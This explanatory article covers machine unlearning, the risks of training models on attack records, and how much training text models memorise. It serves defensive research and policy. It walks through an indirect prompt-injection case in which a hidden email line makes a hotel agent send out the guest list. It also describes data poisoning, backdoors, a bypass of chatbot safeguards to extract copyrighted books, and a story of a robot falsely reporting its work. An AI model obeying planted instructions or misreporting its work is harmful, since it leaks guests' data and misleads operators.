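# Machine unlearning and whether AI models should be trained on harmful examples

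## How training data shapes what a model knows and does

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer reflects chosen data, knowledge or abilities. Interest in it comes partly from the fact that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that include descriptions of attacks, weapons and bad conduct. A harmful example is a training text that contains dangerous information, demonstrates bad conduct or records an attack. A developer can train on such a text, keep it out beforehand (data filtering), train on it and try to undo the effects later, or store it outside the model. Each choice depends on assumptions about how a text changes a model during training, and these are easier to judge with an understanding of how training works.

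### Weights and next-word prediction

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody enters facts one by one, as in a database. The model uses the same set of weights to answer a chemistry question and to write a poem.

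The basic exercise is prediction. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that really came next: here −ln 0.6, about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 it would have been about 0.11. Training works out the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way downhill. With θ for the weights, η for the size of the step and p(u) for the probability of the training token u in its context:

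θ(new) = θ(old) + η ∇ log p(u)

At the output, the step pushes "Paris" up in proportion to what it lacked (1 − 0.6 = 0.4) and pushes "Lyon" down by 0.3 and the rest by 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) calls this signal the token force and follows it back through the layers. Since every prediction uses the same weights, a step taken for one token also shifts the others. For some other token o, in some other context, the change is roughly

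Δ log p(o) ≈ η ∇ log p(o) · ∇ log p(u)

The dot product is large when both predictions depend on the same weights in the same direction. Training on u then makes o more likely. If they depend on the same weights in opposite directions, o becomes less likely, and if they depend on mostly different weights, o changes little. These changes add up over all the tokens of a document. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) use the term "learning dynamics" for this effect of learning specific examples on a model's predictions for other examples.

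Each training step combines the gradients from a batch of many documents. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of a single passage by resuming training from saved copies of a partly trained model and inserting short texts about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. The probability of the invented facts began to rise at once, more for the exact wording than for a paraphrase. It peaked several steps later, because the training algorithm carries part of each gradient into the following steps, and then fell as training continued on other text. One document therefore has a small effect that partly fades, and repeated encounters build it up.

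### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and a harmful example can enter at any of them. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the models learned to predict text from a collection of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained them on 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, a stage called midtraining, and on another 50 or 100 billion to get them used to long documents.

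The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training in answering people. Post-training shapes how it responds. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the model on written-out responses. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and people other than the developer can do it too. The team then used preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the version with 32 billion weights, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The two phases overlap somewhat, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

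Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with responses that decline them, or has human raters score responses and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension called adversarial training, in which developers write attacks meant to draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to resist them. These methods change how the model is likely to respond to a given request, but they don't necessarily change what it could say about the subject, so a request in unfamiliar wording may still get an answer.

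Refusal data contains harmful requests, but a developer can compute the loss on the response alone. The request then serves as context, and training does not directly reward the model for writing requests like it. If the same words appeared in a pretraining document, the model would be trained to predict them.

### Content and conduct in one example

If a model is trained on a transcript in which a tutor correctly explains to a pupil why the sky is blue, but does so with a sneer, it becomes more likely both to give that explanation and to sneer after a pupil's question. The loss sums over the tokens that carry the explanation and those that carry the sneer, without marking which to learn from and which to ignore. Whether the model then also sneers when answering questions about history depends on how much the gradients for the two kinds of answer overlap.

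That argument rests on the mechanism, and the direct evidence for it comes from related cases. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) separated the changes that occur when a model trains further on text from one field. The model's topic and style biases changed quickly and took up little of its capacity. It learned facts more slowly, and they accounted for only a small fraction of the total change in probabilities. The study looked at whole collections of text, and style is narrower than conduct, but the result suggests that a model can pick up how a text is written before it learns what the text says.

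*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of training on single texts. After training on a fanciful passage that linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about countries or jobs. Each text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, far more often than a stray web page would appear in pretraining.

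### Four kinds of harmful example

The most obvious harmful training documents are those that contain dangerous facts. A mild example is a page in a household manual that lists which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The page is meant as a warning, but it also gives a hint to a reader with bad intentions. Knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes is called dual-use knowledge, and it includes a good deal of biology and computer security.

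Training data can demonstrate bad behavior without containing any dangerous information. For example, in one transcript a student might write that seven times eight is 54, and the tutor might see the mistake but praise the answer anyway. Training a model on that transcript makes it more likely to flatter.

An attack record is a stored account of an attack on a system, such as a malicious prompt, a log or an incident report. For example, a museum's ticket chatbot might receive a message telling it to forget its rules and give away free entry. The staff file the message with the chatbot's reply and a note on what they changed afterwards. Defenders want such records because they show what attackers try. The effect of training a model on a record depends on which text the developer trains it to predict. If the model predicts the malicious message, it gets practice in writing such messages. If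 it predicts a label such as "attack", it gets practice in recognising them, and if it predicts a reply that complies with the message, it gets practice in complying.

Some training texts describe AI systems misbehaving, such as a short story about a robot vacuum cleaner that sweeps dust under the rug and reports that the floor is clean. Nobody could use this story to do damage, but stories like it associate AI assistants with deceit, which makes deceit more likely in text about them. This is a concern because post-training casts the model as an AI assistant.

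Documents often belong to several kinds at once. The full transcript of a successful attack on a chatbot records the attack, shows the chatbot behaving badly, and may quote the dangerous answer. The kinds are still worth keeping apart because a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, a filter that searches for pathogen names won't catch text in which a tutor flatters a student.

### Where a developer can act

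Before training, the developer chooses the data. A document left out does not directly affect the model's weights, although the model may learn the same facts from another document. Bengio and colleagues note that training datasets are so large that it is hard to be sure all harmful material has been removed. A developer who comes to regret excluding material must repeat weeks of work or add the material at a later stage.

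During training, the developer can keep harmful text and choose at which stage to include it, how often, with what label, and whether to train the model to predict it or respond to it. Refusal training and adversarial training are examples of this approach. After training, the developer can change the finished weights, for example through unlearning.

The remaining measures work outside the model while it is in use. A detector is a separate model or classifier that flags harmful inputs, outputs or documents. Developers can also monitor for patterns of misuse or control who gets access to what. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest giving everyday users a model without hazardous knowledge and giving approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, the unrestricted model. Developers can change these outside measures without retraining the model.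 They generally combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

How much each layer helps depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps them, and users only send in text and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring. Someone running the model on a private machine can leave the detector out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can fine-tune it away. Adding knowledge that was never in the training data takes more work, because the user must find the material and train the model on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues,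 2026) describes careful curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", though Li and colleagues point out that users may put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning.

Customers can also change a closed model's weights with harmful examples if the provider lets them fine-tune it through its own service. But the provider still controls access to the altered model, so it can inspect the customer's data or, as Li and colleagues propose, apply unlearning before serving the result.

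Open models also differ in how much their developers release. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions along with its final weights, so outsiders can look up which texts it was trained on. They couldn't do this with the final weights alone.

### Two tests and what their scores mean

To tell whether a method removed dangerous knowledge and spared the rest, researchers need to measure each separately. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, using four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biological, chemical and computer security. Because publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread it, Li and colleagues collected questions on its precursors, components and closely related topics, and removed sensitive material. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge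 to help an attacker much, but a high score does not prove a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

Researchers use MMLU to check that a model has kept its useful abilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. After each question, the model assigns probabilities to the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 90%.

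With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on either test, so a score of 25% should be read as no knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and a fall from 65% to 45% halves the model's margin above chance. Scores on small question sets are also noisy. On 100 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%.

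A score of 25% does not by itself show that the knowledge has gone. A model that answers "A" to every question will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, even if its weights still contain the knowledge. A score far below 25% suggests that the model has some information about the right answers, because it would need this to avoid them so reliably. Both tests also measure only whether a model can pick out a correct statement, which is easier than producing one unprompted and very different from carrying out a task.

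MMLU's breadth also weakens it as a check on side effects. If a model's accuracy fell from 85% to chance in one subject and stayed the same in the other 56, its average across equally weighted subjects would drop by about one point.

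## The argument for storing attack knowledge apart from training updates

An organisation that runs an AI system sooner or later collects attack records, and it has to decide whether to train on them. One position is that it should catalogue the records for its defenders and let only reviewed examples change how the model behaves. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training a model on an attack record can teach it the attack as well as the response to it.
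2. What enters the weights is hard to take out.
3. Defenders need attack knowledge that is detailed and current.
4. Defenders can hold that knowledge outside the model, where they can correct it, restrict it and delete it.

The first two are reasons to keep raw records out of the weights. The other two are reasons to keep the records anyway.

### One log and four uses for it

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions through other software, to look up reservations and answer guests' emails. One email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send tomorrow's guest list to an outside address. The agent sends the list. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection. Someone plants an instruction in text that the agent will process, and the agent follows it as if it came from the operator. The hotel's log now contains the email, the agent's stated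 reasoning, its call to the mail software and the guest list it sent.

The hotel could fine-tune the agent on the log as it stands, or first write a corrected version in which the agent answers the guest's question, leaves the list alone and reports the hidden line. It could also use the log to train a detector, file it in a searchable store, or keep it as a test case and replay the email to each new version of the agent.

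| Use of the log | What the agent's model learns | What the hotel can reverse | What an outsider could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the raw log | To obey the hidden line, and perhaps to write similar ones | Everything, if it restores older weights; otherwise it must try unlearning | Possibly parts of the email and the guest list, by prompting the model |
| Training on a corrected log | To ignore the hidden line, and perhaps similar ones | The same as for the raw log | Probably less, if the guest list is gone and the loss covers only the reply |
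| Detector or searchable store | Nothing, unless text from the store enters its prompt | The hotel can delete the entry and retrain or replace the detector | What the detector misses, by repeated attempts; any entry that a connected model can retrieve |
| Test case | Nothing, as long as the log stays out of training | The hotel can delete or rewrite the case | Nothing from the model, but the whole log if the file leaks |

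### Premise 1: an attack record can teach the attack

If we treat sending the list as a single prediction, the model might give it a probability of 0.7 after reading the email, and give the correct reply 0.3. Training on the raw log pushes sending up by 0.3 and the correct reply down by the same amount. Training on the corrected log pushes the correct reply up by 0.7 and sending down by 0.7. The two logs contain the same email but move the model in opposite directions. In both cases, the hotel should leave the email itself out of the loss, as developers can with the requests in refusal data.

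NHIMG, a practitioners' group concerned with the security of machine accounts, warns that an agent which learns from compromised action logs may reproduce unsafe tool use. It offers no experiment to support this, though the warning is consistent with the arithmetic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes three real cases of a related problem in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in real time, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the filter that Gmail was training on incoming mail, and others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify that family. In each case the attackers counted on the system being updated with whatever they sent. If the hotel fed its logs straight into training, anyone with its email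 address could write part of the training data.

The oldest objection to this premise is that engineers have long made models more robust by training them on attacks. NIST lists adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient against inputs altered to fool a classifier. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, also recommends it, according to a copy kept by the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL. But OWASP's *2. Input threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, explains that the model gives the wrong output for these inputs, and the developer adds them to the training set with the right one. Because the method depends on this correction, it supports training on the corrected log but not on the raw one.

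Training on even the corrected log may not help much. OWASP warns that adversarial training can overfit and may not work against new attack methods, and NIST adds that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problem is worse for language models. Researchers could define an attack on an image classifier as a change of limited size to the picture, and train against the worst such change. They have no comparable limit for text, so developers train against the attacks they know, and the resulting security can't be quantified. For example, the hotel's agent might learn to ignore an instruction in white text but still obey the same instruction in an attachment.

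### Knowing an attack and being disposed to carry it out

The premise also conflates learning about an attack with becoming disposed to carry it out. A model knows an attack if it can describe, recognise or reconstruct it when a task requires that. It is disposed to carry the attack out if it is likely to do so in its ordinary work. The hotel would like its agent to have the knowledge without the disposition.

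An agent that has never encountered a prompt injection can also obey one, as long as it can read an email and send another. Weapons knowledge is different. Rando and colleagues write that much recent research is based on the idea that attacks on a model can never succeed if the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. The case for keeping a record out of the weights is therefore much stronger when the record contains a dangerous recipe than when it contains a trick that works on agents.

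One objection is that knowledge and conduct can't be separated inside a network, because both depend on the same weights. Teaching the agent to explain prompt injections might make it more likely to obey them, or less. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. An attacker could therefore still trigger a behaviour that training has only made less likely. This makes the distinction between knowledge and conduct a matter of degree, but it is still useful, because an agent that sends out the guest list once in a million such emails is much safer than one that does so seven times in ten.

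An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train three copies of one model, one on raw logs, one on corrected logs and one on an equal number of harmless logs. They would then test all three on attacks that none had encountered, measuring separately how often each obeys and how well each can identify or write an attack. If the copy trained on corrected logs recognised more attacks and obeyed fewer, knowledge and conduct would be separable enough for the hotel's purposes. If the copy trained on raw logs obeyed no more often than the one trained on harmless logs, that would be evidence against premise 1.

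### Premise 2: what enters the weights is hard to take out

Developers can delete an attack from a catalogue, but a model's weights contain no separate entry for each training example. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* tells developers to look for manipulated samples before training, because they can't apply that control to a trained model. NIST lists unlearning as a possible remedy for harmful knowledge, but notes that attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned data.

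Taken literally, though, the premise is too strong, because the hotel can completely undo a fine-tuning update in two ways. It can restore a copy of the weights saved before fine-tuning, though the agent then loses whatever it has learned since. It can also store the result of fine-tuning as a small set of added weights and remove them later. But the hotel has to know which update contained the log and still have the older weights. Neither method helps a developer who finds the log among billions of documents used in pretraining, or one who has already released the weights for download.

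Some effects of training also fade by themselves, as the invented facts did in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. NIST reports that when several parties train a model jointly and one of them plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), the model mostly loses the backdoor once that party stops contributing regularly. But attackers can make it last longer by placing it in the least used weights, and a defender can't rely on forgetting unless someone has measured it.

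Until the log's effects on the model are gone, an outsider may be able to recover some of its text. Models can reproduce parts of their training data, and NIST observes that extraction works better the more of the text the attacker already has. The person who wrote the malicious email to the hotel has the opening of the log word for word, and could feed it to the agent to try to get the guest list that follows. Training once on a single log may well be too little for this to work. The corrected log avoids most of the danger if the hotel removes the guest list from it.

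To test the premise, researchers would need to train a model on the log, apply unlearning, and compare its behaviour with that of an otherwise identical model that never trained on the log. Even if the two behave alike, the first may retain some knowledge of the attack. Researchers would therefore also need to train both models on the attack and measure how much training each needs to learn it. If the unlearned model needs much less, it has retained some of that knowledge.

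### Premise 3: defenders need detail, and they need it soon

Real attackers don't always do what researchers expect. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites built to steal passwords. The detector passed uncertain cases to human analysts, and the researchers identified 100 among 4,600 of these that attackers had altered to evade it. The research literature concentrates on alterations computed by optimisation, but these attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, so a defender who knew only the literature would have prepared for the wrong kind of alteration.

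Institutions already treat attack knowledge as something that needs frequent updating. MITRE (2025) announced that it would expand ATLAS with data from real-world observations and speed up the sharing of anonymised information about attacks and failures. OWASP describes the contest with attackers as an arms race and advises defenders to update their detection patterns constantly from outside sources. A catalogue can take a new entry the same day, while a model's weights stay fixed until its next update.

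It is less clear how much detail defenders need. OWASP notes that pairs of successful attacks and their outputs help attackers construct new ones, and the hotel's log contains such a pair. Other hotels might be able to protect themselves with a summary saying that emails can carry invisible instructions, but they would need the original to train a detector on it or to find out why their existing detector missed it. One could measure the difference by giving some defenders full records and others summaries, some fresh and some a year old, and comparing how many of the next month's attacks each group catches. For now, the phishing study is decent evidence that real records matter, but it gives little indication of how complete they must be.

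### Premise 4: the knowledge can live outside the model

A log kept outside the weights can still reach the model. Many agents search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. If the hotel files the email in a collection that its own agent searches, the hidden line re-enters the prompt whenever a search returns it, and the agent may obey it again. OWASP calls this stored injection. To prevent it, the hotel needs to either let only its security staff and their tools search the log or make the malicious text harmless.

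Such stores also leak. According to NIST, users can get database rows and passages of documents out of a connected model just by asking, even when the operator meant the model only to summarise. Attackers can also plant documents in a store, and researchers have shown that a single one can be enough to steer a model's answers. OWASP concludes that a store which feeds a model should have the same security controls as training data. The store's remaining advantage is that the hotel can find the bad entry and remove it.

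The hotel may not be allowed to delete everything. OWASP recommends that investigators suspend the routine deletion of logs after an incident and store the evidence so that tampering would be visible. It also cites EU rules under which organisations are expected to keep certain records for years. The hotel can still remove the log from the searchable store and lock the original away. This gives it more control than it would have over the weights, but less than is claimed in premise 4.

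The most serious objection is that a model ignorant of an attack may fail to recognise it. NIST says that removing harmful material from training data may prevent a model from learning harmful abilities but may also make it worse at detecting harmful content. The usual reply is to use a separate detector to recognise attacks. This moves the attack knowledge into a second set of weights instead of keeping it out of weights altogether, but a detector that only returns a label can't carry out an attacker's instructions, such as emailing someone a guest list. However, NIST warns that detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Ordinary hotel mail also contains many harmless instructions, such as requests to resend a booking confirmation, so a detector that flags every instruction would be useless.

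Researchers should therefore test whole systems to find out whether outside knowledge is an adequate substitute. They could compare an agent trained on attack examples with one trained without them, place both behind the same detector, and count missed attacks and false alarms on new emails. If the two did equally well, the ignorance objection would be much weaker.

### When a test case stops testing

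Keeping the log as a test case looks like the safest choice, since the agent learns nothing from it. The hotel replays the email, and the agent's new version passes if it leaves the guest list alone. NHIMG recommends testing a group of related cases with different wording and context, and checking the agent's actions as well as its words, because an acceptable reply can accompany a harmful tool call.

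If the hotel also trains on the log, a pass shows only that the agent has learned to handle this email, not that it resists hidden instructions in general. Rewording the email for the test doesn't help much if the trick is the same. The hotel would do better to divide its records into training and test sets before any training, with each type of attack entirely in one set. A case that has been used for training is then useful only for checking whether a later update has undone the fix.

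This separation is hard to guarantee for large models. Rando and colleagues write that a truly held-out test set "no longer really exists", because developers train on vast collections in which similar or identical text can appear in many places, and they rarely publish the contents. This also casts doubt on premise 4. If the hotel publishes its log to help other defenders, a developer may collect the page for the next round of pretraining, which would put the record in the weights. MITRE runs a protected scheme for sharing anonymised incidents, which lowers that risk but also limits who can learn from them.

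Testers can at least measure contamination by comparing an agent's results on the old case with its results on newly written attacks of the same difficulty. A large gap suggests that the old case has become too easy. NIST wants designers to try to break their own new defences, and wants those defences tested against attacks the designers did not foresee. It cites one group of researchers who got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each. A fixed set of old logs can't provide that kind of test, even if nobody has ever trained on it.

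### What published guidance recommends

OWASP's advice on responding to incidents comes close to the argument's conclusion. It suggests adding new attack patterns to tests, refining detector thresholds and updating validation checks. Its examples don't include retraining the model, although OWASP accepts adversarial training elsewhere. OWASP also tells developers to keep training and test data in separate areas with restricted access. That advice is about theft and tampering, so it supports separate storage without endorsing the argument's reasoning about what models learn.

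NHIMG states the rule most directly. It recommends separating an agent's training data from its activity logs and having a person review any retraining that could change the agent's behaviour. It would allow malicious examples for robustness testing if they are kept apart from the data that defines normal operation. If an organisation can't tell which records from an incident are bad, NHIMG leans towards treating the whole period as suspect. For the hotel, this would mean setting aside every log from the earliest point at which a hidden instruction could have arrived. NHIMG concedes that there is "no universal standard for this yet", and its advice is a practitioner's judgement, which carries less authority than guidance from NIST or OWASP.

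OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy post-training data. At the hotel, one employee might draft the corrected reply and another check that it is correct and that the guest list has been removed. Neither can tell from reading the reply what the model will generalise from it, so the hotel would still have to test the retrained agent on attacks kept out of training.

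## Memorisation: what models keep of their training text

If the hotel trains its agent on the raw log, the weights may keep a slight tendency to obey hidden instructions, or they may keep the guest list itself. Studies of how much text models keep have mostly used published writing, and much of the recent work has focused on novels because of copyright disputes.

A model has memorised a piece of training text when its weights store that text and it can reproduce it. A model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without having memorised any particular document, because the fact appears in countless documents. But if it continues an obscure newspaper column word for word for two paragraphs, it must have kept something of that column. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes how training sometimes captures general relationships across many texts and sometimes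 encodes a particular sequence.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can't read memorised text directly off a model's weights, so they try to get the model to produce it, which they call extraction. The standard test for verbatim memorisation takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The software picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), so the result is yes or no.

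Testing this way requires a copy of the training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines extractable memorisation as the training data that someone can efficiently get out of a model by querying it, without knowing beforehand what the training data contained. Extraction results are lower bounds on memorisation, because a model may also have memorised passages that nobody has yet found a way to extract.

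In everyday use, chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaced the yes or no with a probability. The tester runs the model over the passage once, reads off the probability it gives each correct token, and multiplies them:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When one of Meta's early Llama models continued a passage from the novel by greedy decoding, the result differed slightly from the book, so the standard test recorded a failure. Yet the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact wording, or about one in seven. Counting two nearly identical versions as well raised the total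 to 35.8%. The researchers could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, when they required exact wording, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

An attacker can try more than once. If one try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model gives the tokens of a 50-token passage an average probability of 0.9 (the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied). The chance of reproducing the whole passage in one try is then 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is about 99%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the same formula to find the number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success. In this example, a 50% chance takes about 135 tries.

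| Average probability per token | Chance of producing all 50 tokens in one try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | Practically certain |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 10^15 | About 1 in 10^12 |

The chance falls so steeply that even a small p is good evidence of memorisation. At most points, ordinary prose could reasonably continue in several ways, so a model that hasn't memorised a passage will give many of its tokens a probability well below 0.9. One success in 1,000 tries is still of limited use to an outsider, who has to work out which answer is the real text.

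### Early findings

According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could emit memorised passages, particularly those repeated in its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. The growth is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors adds a roughly constant amount to the share of text that testers can extract. When the researchers repeated the analysis on other models, the effect of size held up well, but the effect of repetition was less regular.

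*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) also found that very small test models memorised more when they had more layers. It found less memorisation when the training set was larger.

Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. They also got ChatGPT, a deployed product with safety training, to emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. Its training as a chatbot had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights.

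### Books in open-weight models

Averages over random text don't show how much of a particular document a model has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation book by book, using 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing its second half exactly from the first. That is an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

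Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages that the model would produce at least half the time covered 43%. The team also got the model to generate the whole 304-page book in one continuous run, and the output scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the plaintiffs, coverage was below 0.4% in all three models that the team compared in detail, including Llama 3.1 70B.

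Yet the same model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Across the whole collection, that rate would yield the text of about 1,200 average books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) likewise describes the memorised material as enormous in raw numbers but not in relative terms.

Models of similar size differed a good deal. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Some of this gap may come from differences in the training data, which the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not fully disclosed. The team could also extract more text with longer prompts, getting about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the Llama model with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800.

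A test like this can count lucky guesses or plain copying as memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT exactly reproduced both a line from *Star Trek* and some original prose that wasn't in its training data. The prose was already in the prompt, so ChatGPT only had to repeat it. To catch such errors, researchers can run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and see whether the success rate drops.

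Cooper and colleagues ran such controls, testing Llama models on four books published after the models' training. In the book they describe most fully, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only four short stretches, all famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These were very likely in its training data from elsewhere on the internet. Leaving a book out of the training data therefore doesn't keep out the parts of it that other people quote.

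### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model add refusal training and filters that are meant to stop it from reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. They tried to recover thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Their measure was the share of a book's words that came back in the right order, in nearly exact passages at least 100 words long. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

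| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to start reproducing the book, but didn't need to for Gemini or Grok. Because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run, the table can't show which model memorised most. The book is also an extreme case, since most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team tried a novel that came out after all four models were trained, and none of them could continue it.

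GPT-4.1's low figure partly reflects refusals. It always stopped after the first chapter, and a more intensive version of the test recovered more text. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at that point.

Further training can also bring out text that a chatbot normally withholds. Liu, Mireshghallah and two colleagues report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work brought out books by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text recovered far less. The prompts described the plot but included none of the books' text, so it is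 hard to see where such long verbatim passages could have come from except the original training. The three models also recalled the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. A model's refusal to recite a record is therefore weak evidence that the record has gone, especially if customers can fine-tune the model.

### Courts disagree on whether a model contains a copy

A model that has memorised a book might legally be a copy of that book, even if nobody ever extracts the text. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this within a week of each other.

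On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics, even if the weights stored them only as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. It also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU exception for text and data mining, because that exception covers temporary analysis and not a lasting copy. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* adds that simple requests were enough to get the lyrics, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that the company maintains its models learn statistical relationships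 and store no copies that anyone could simply call up.

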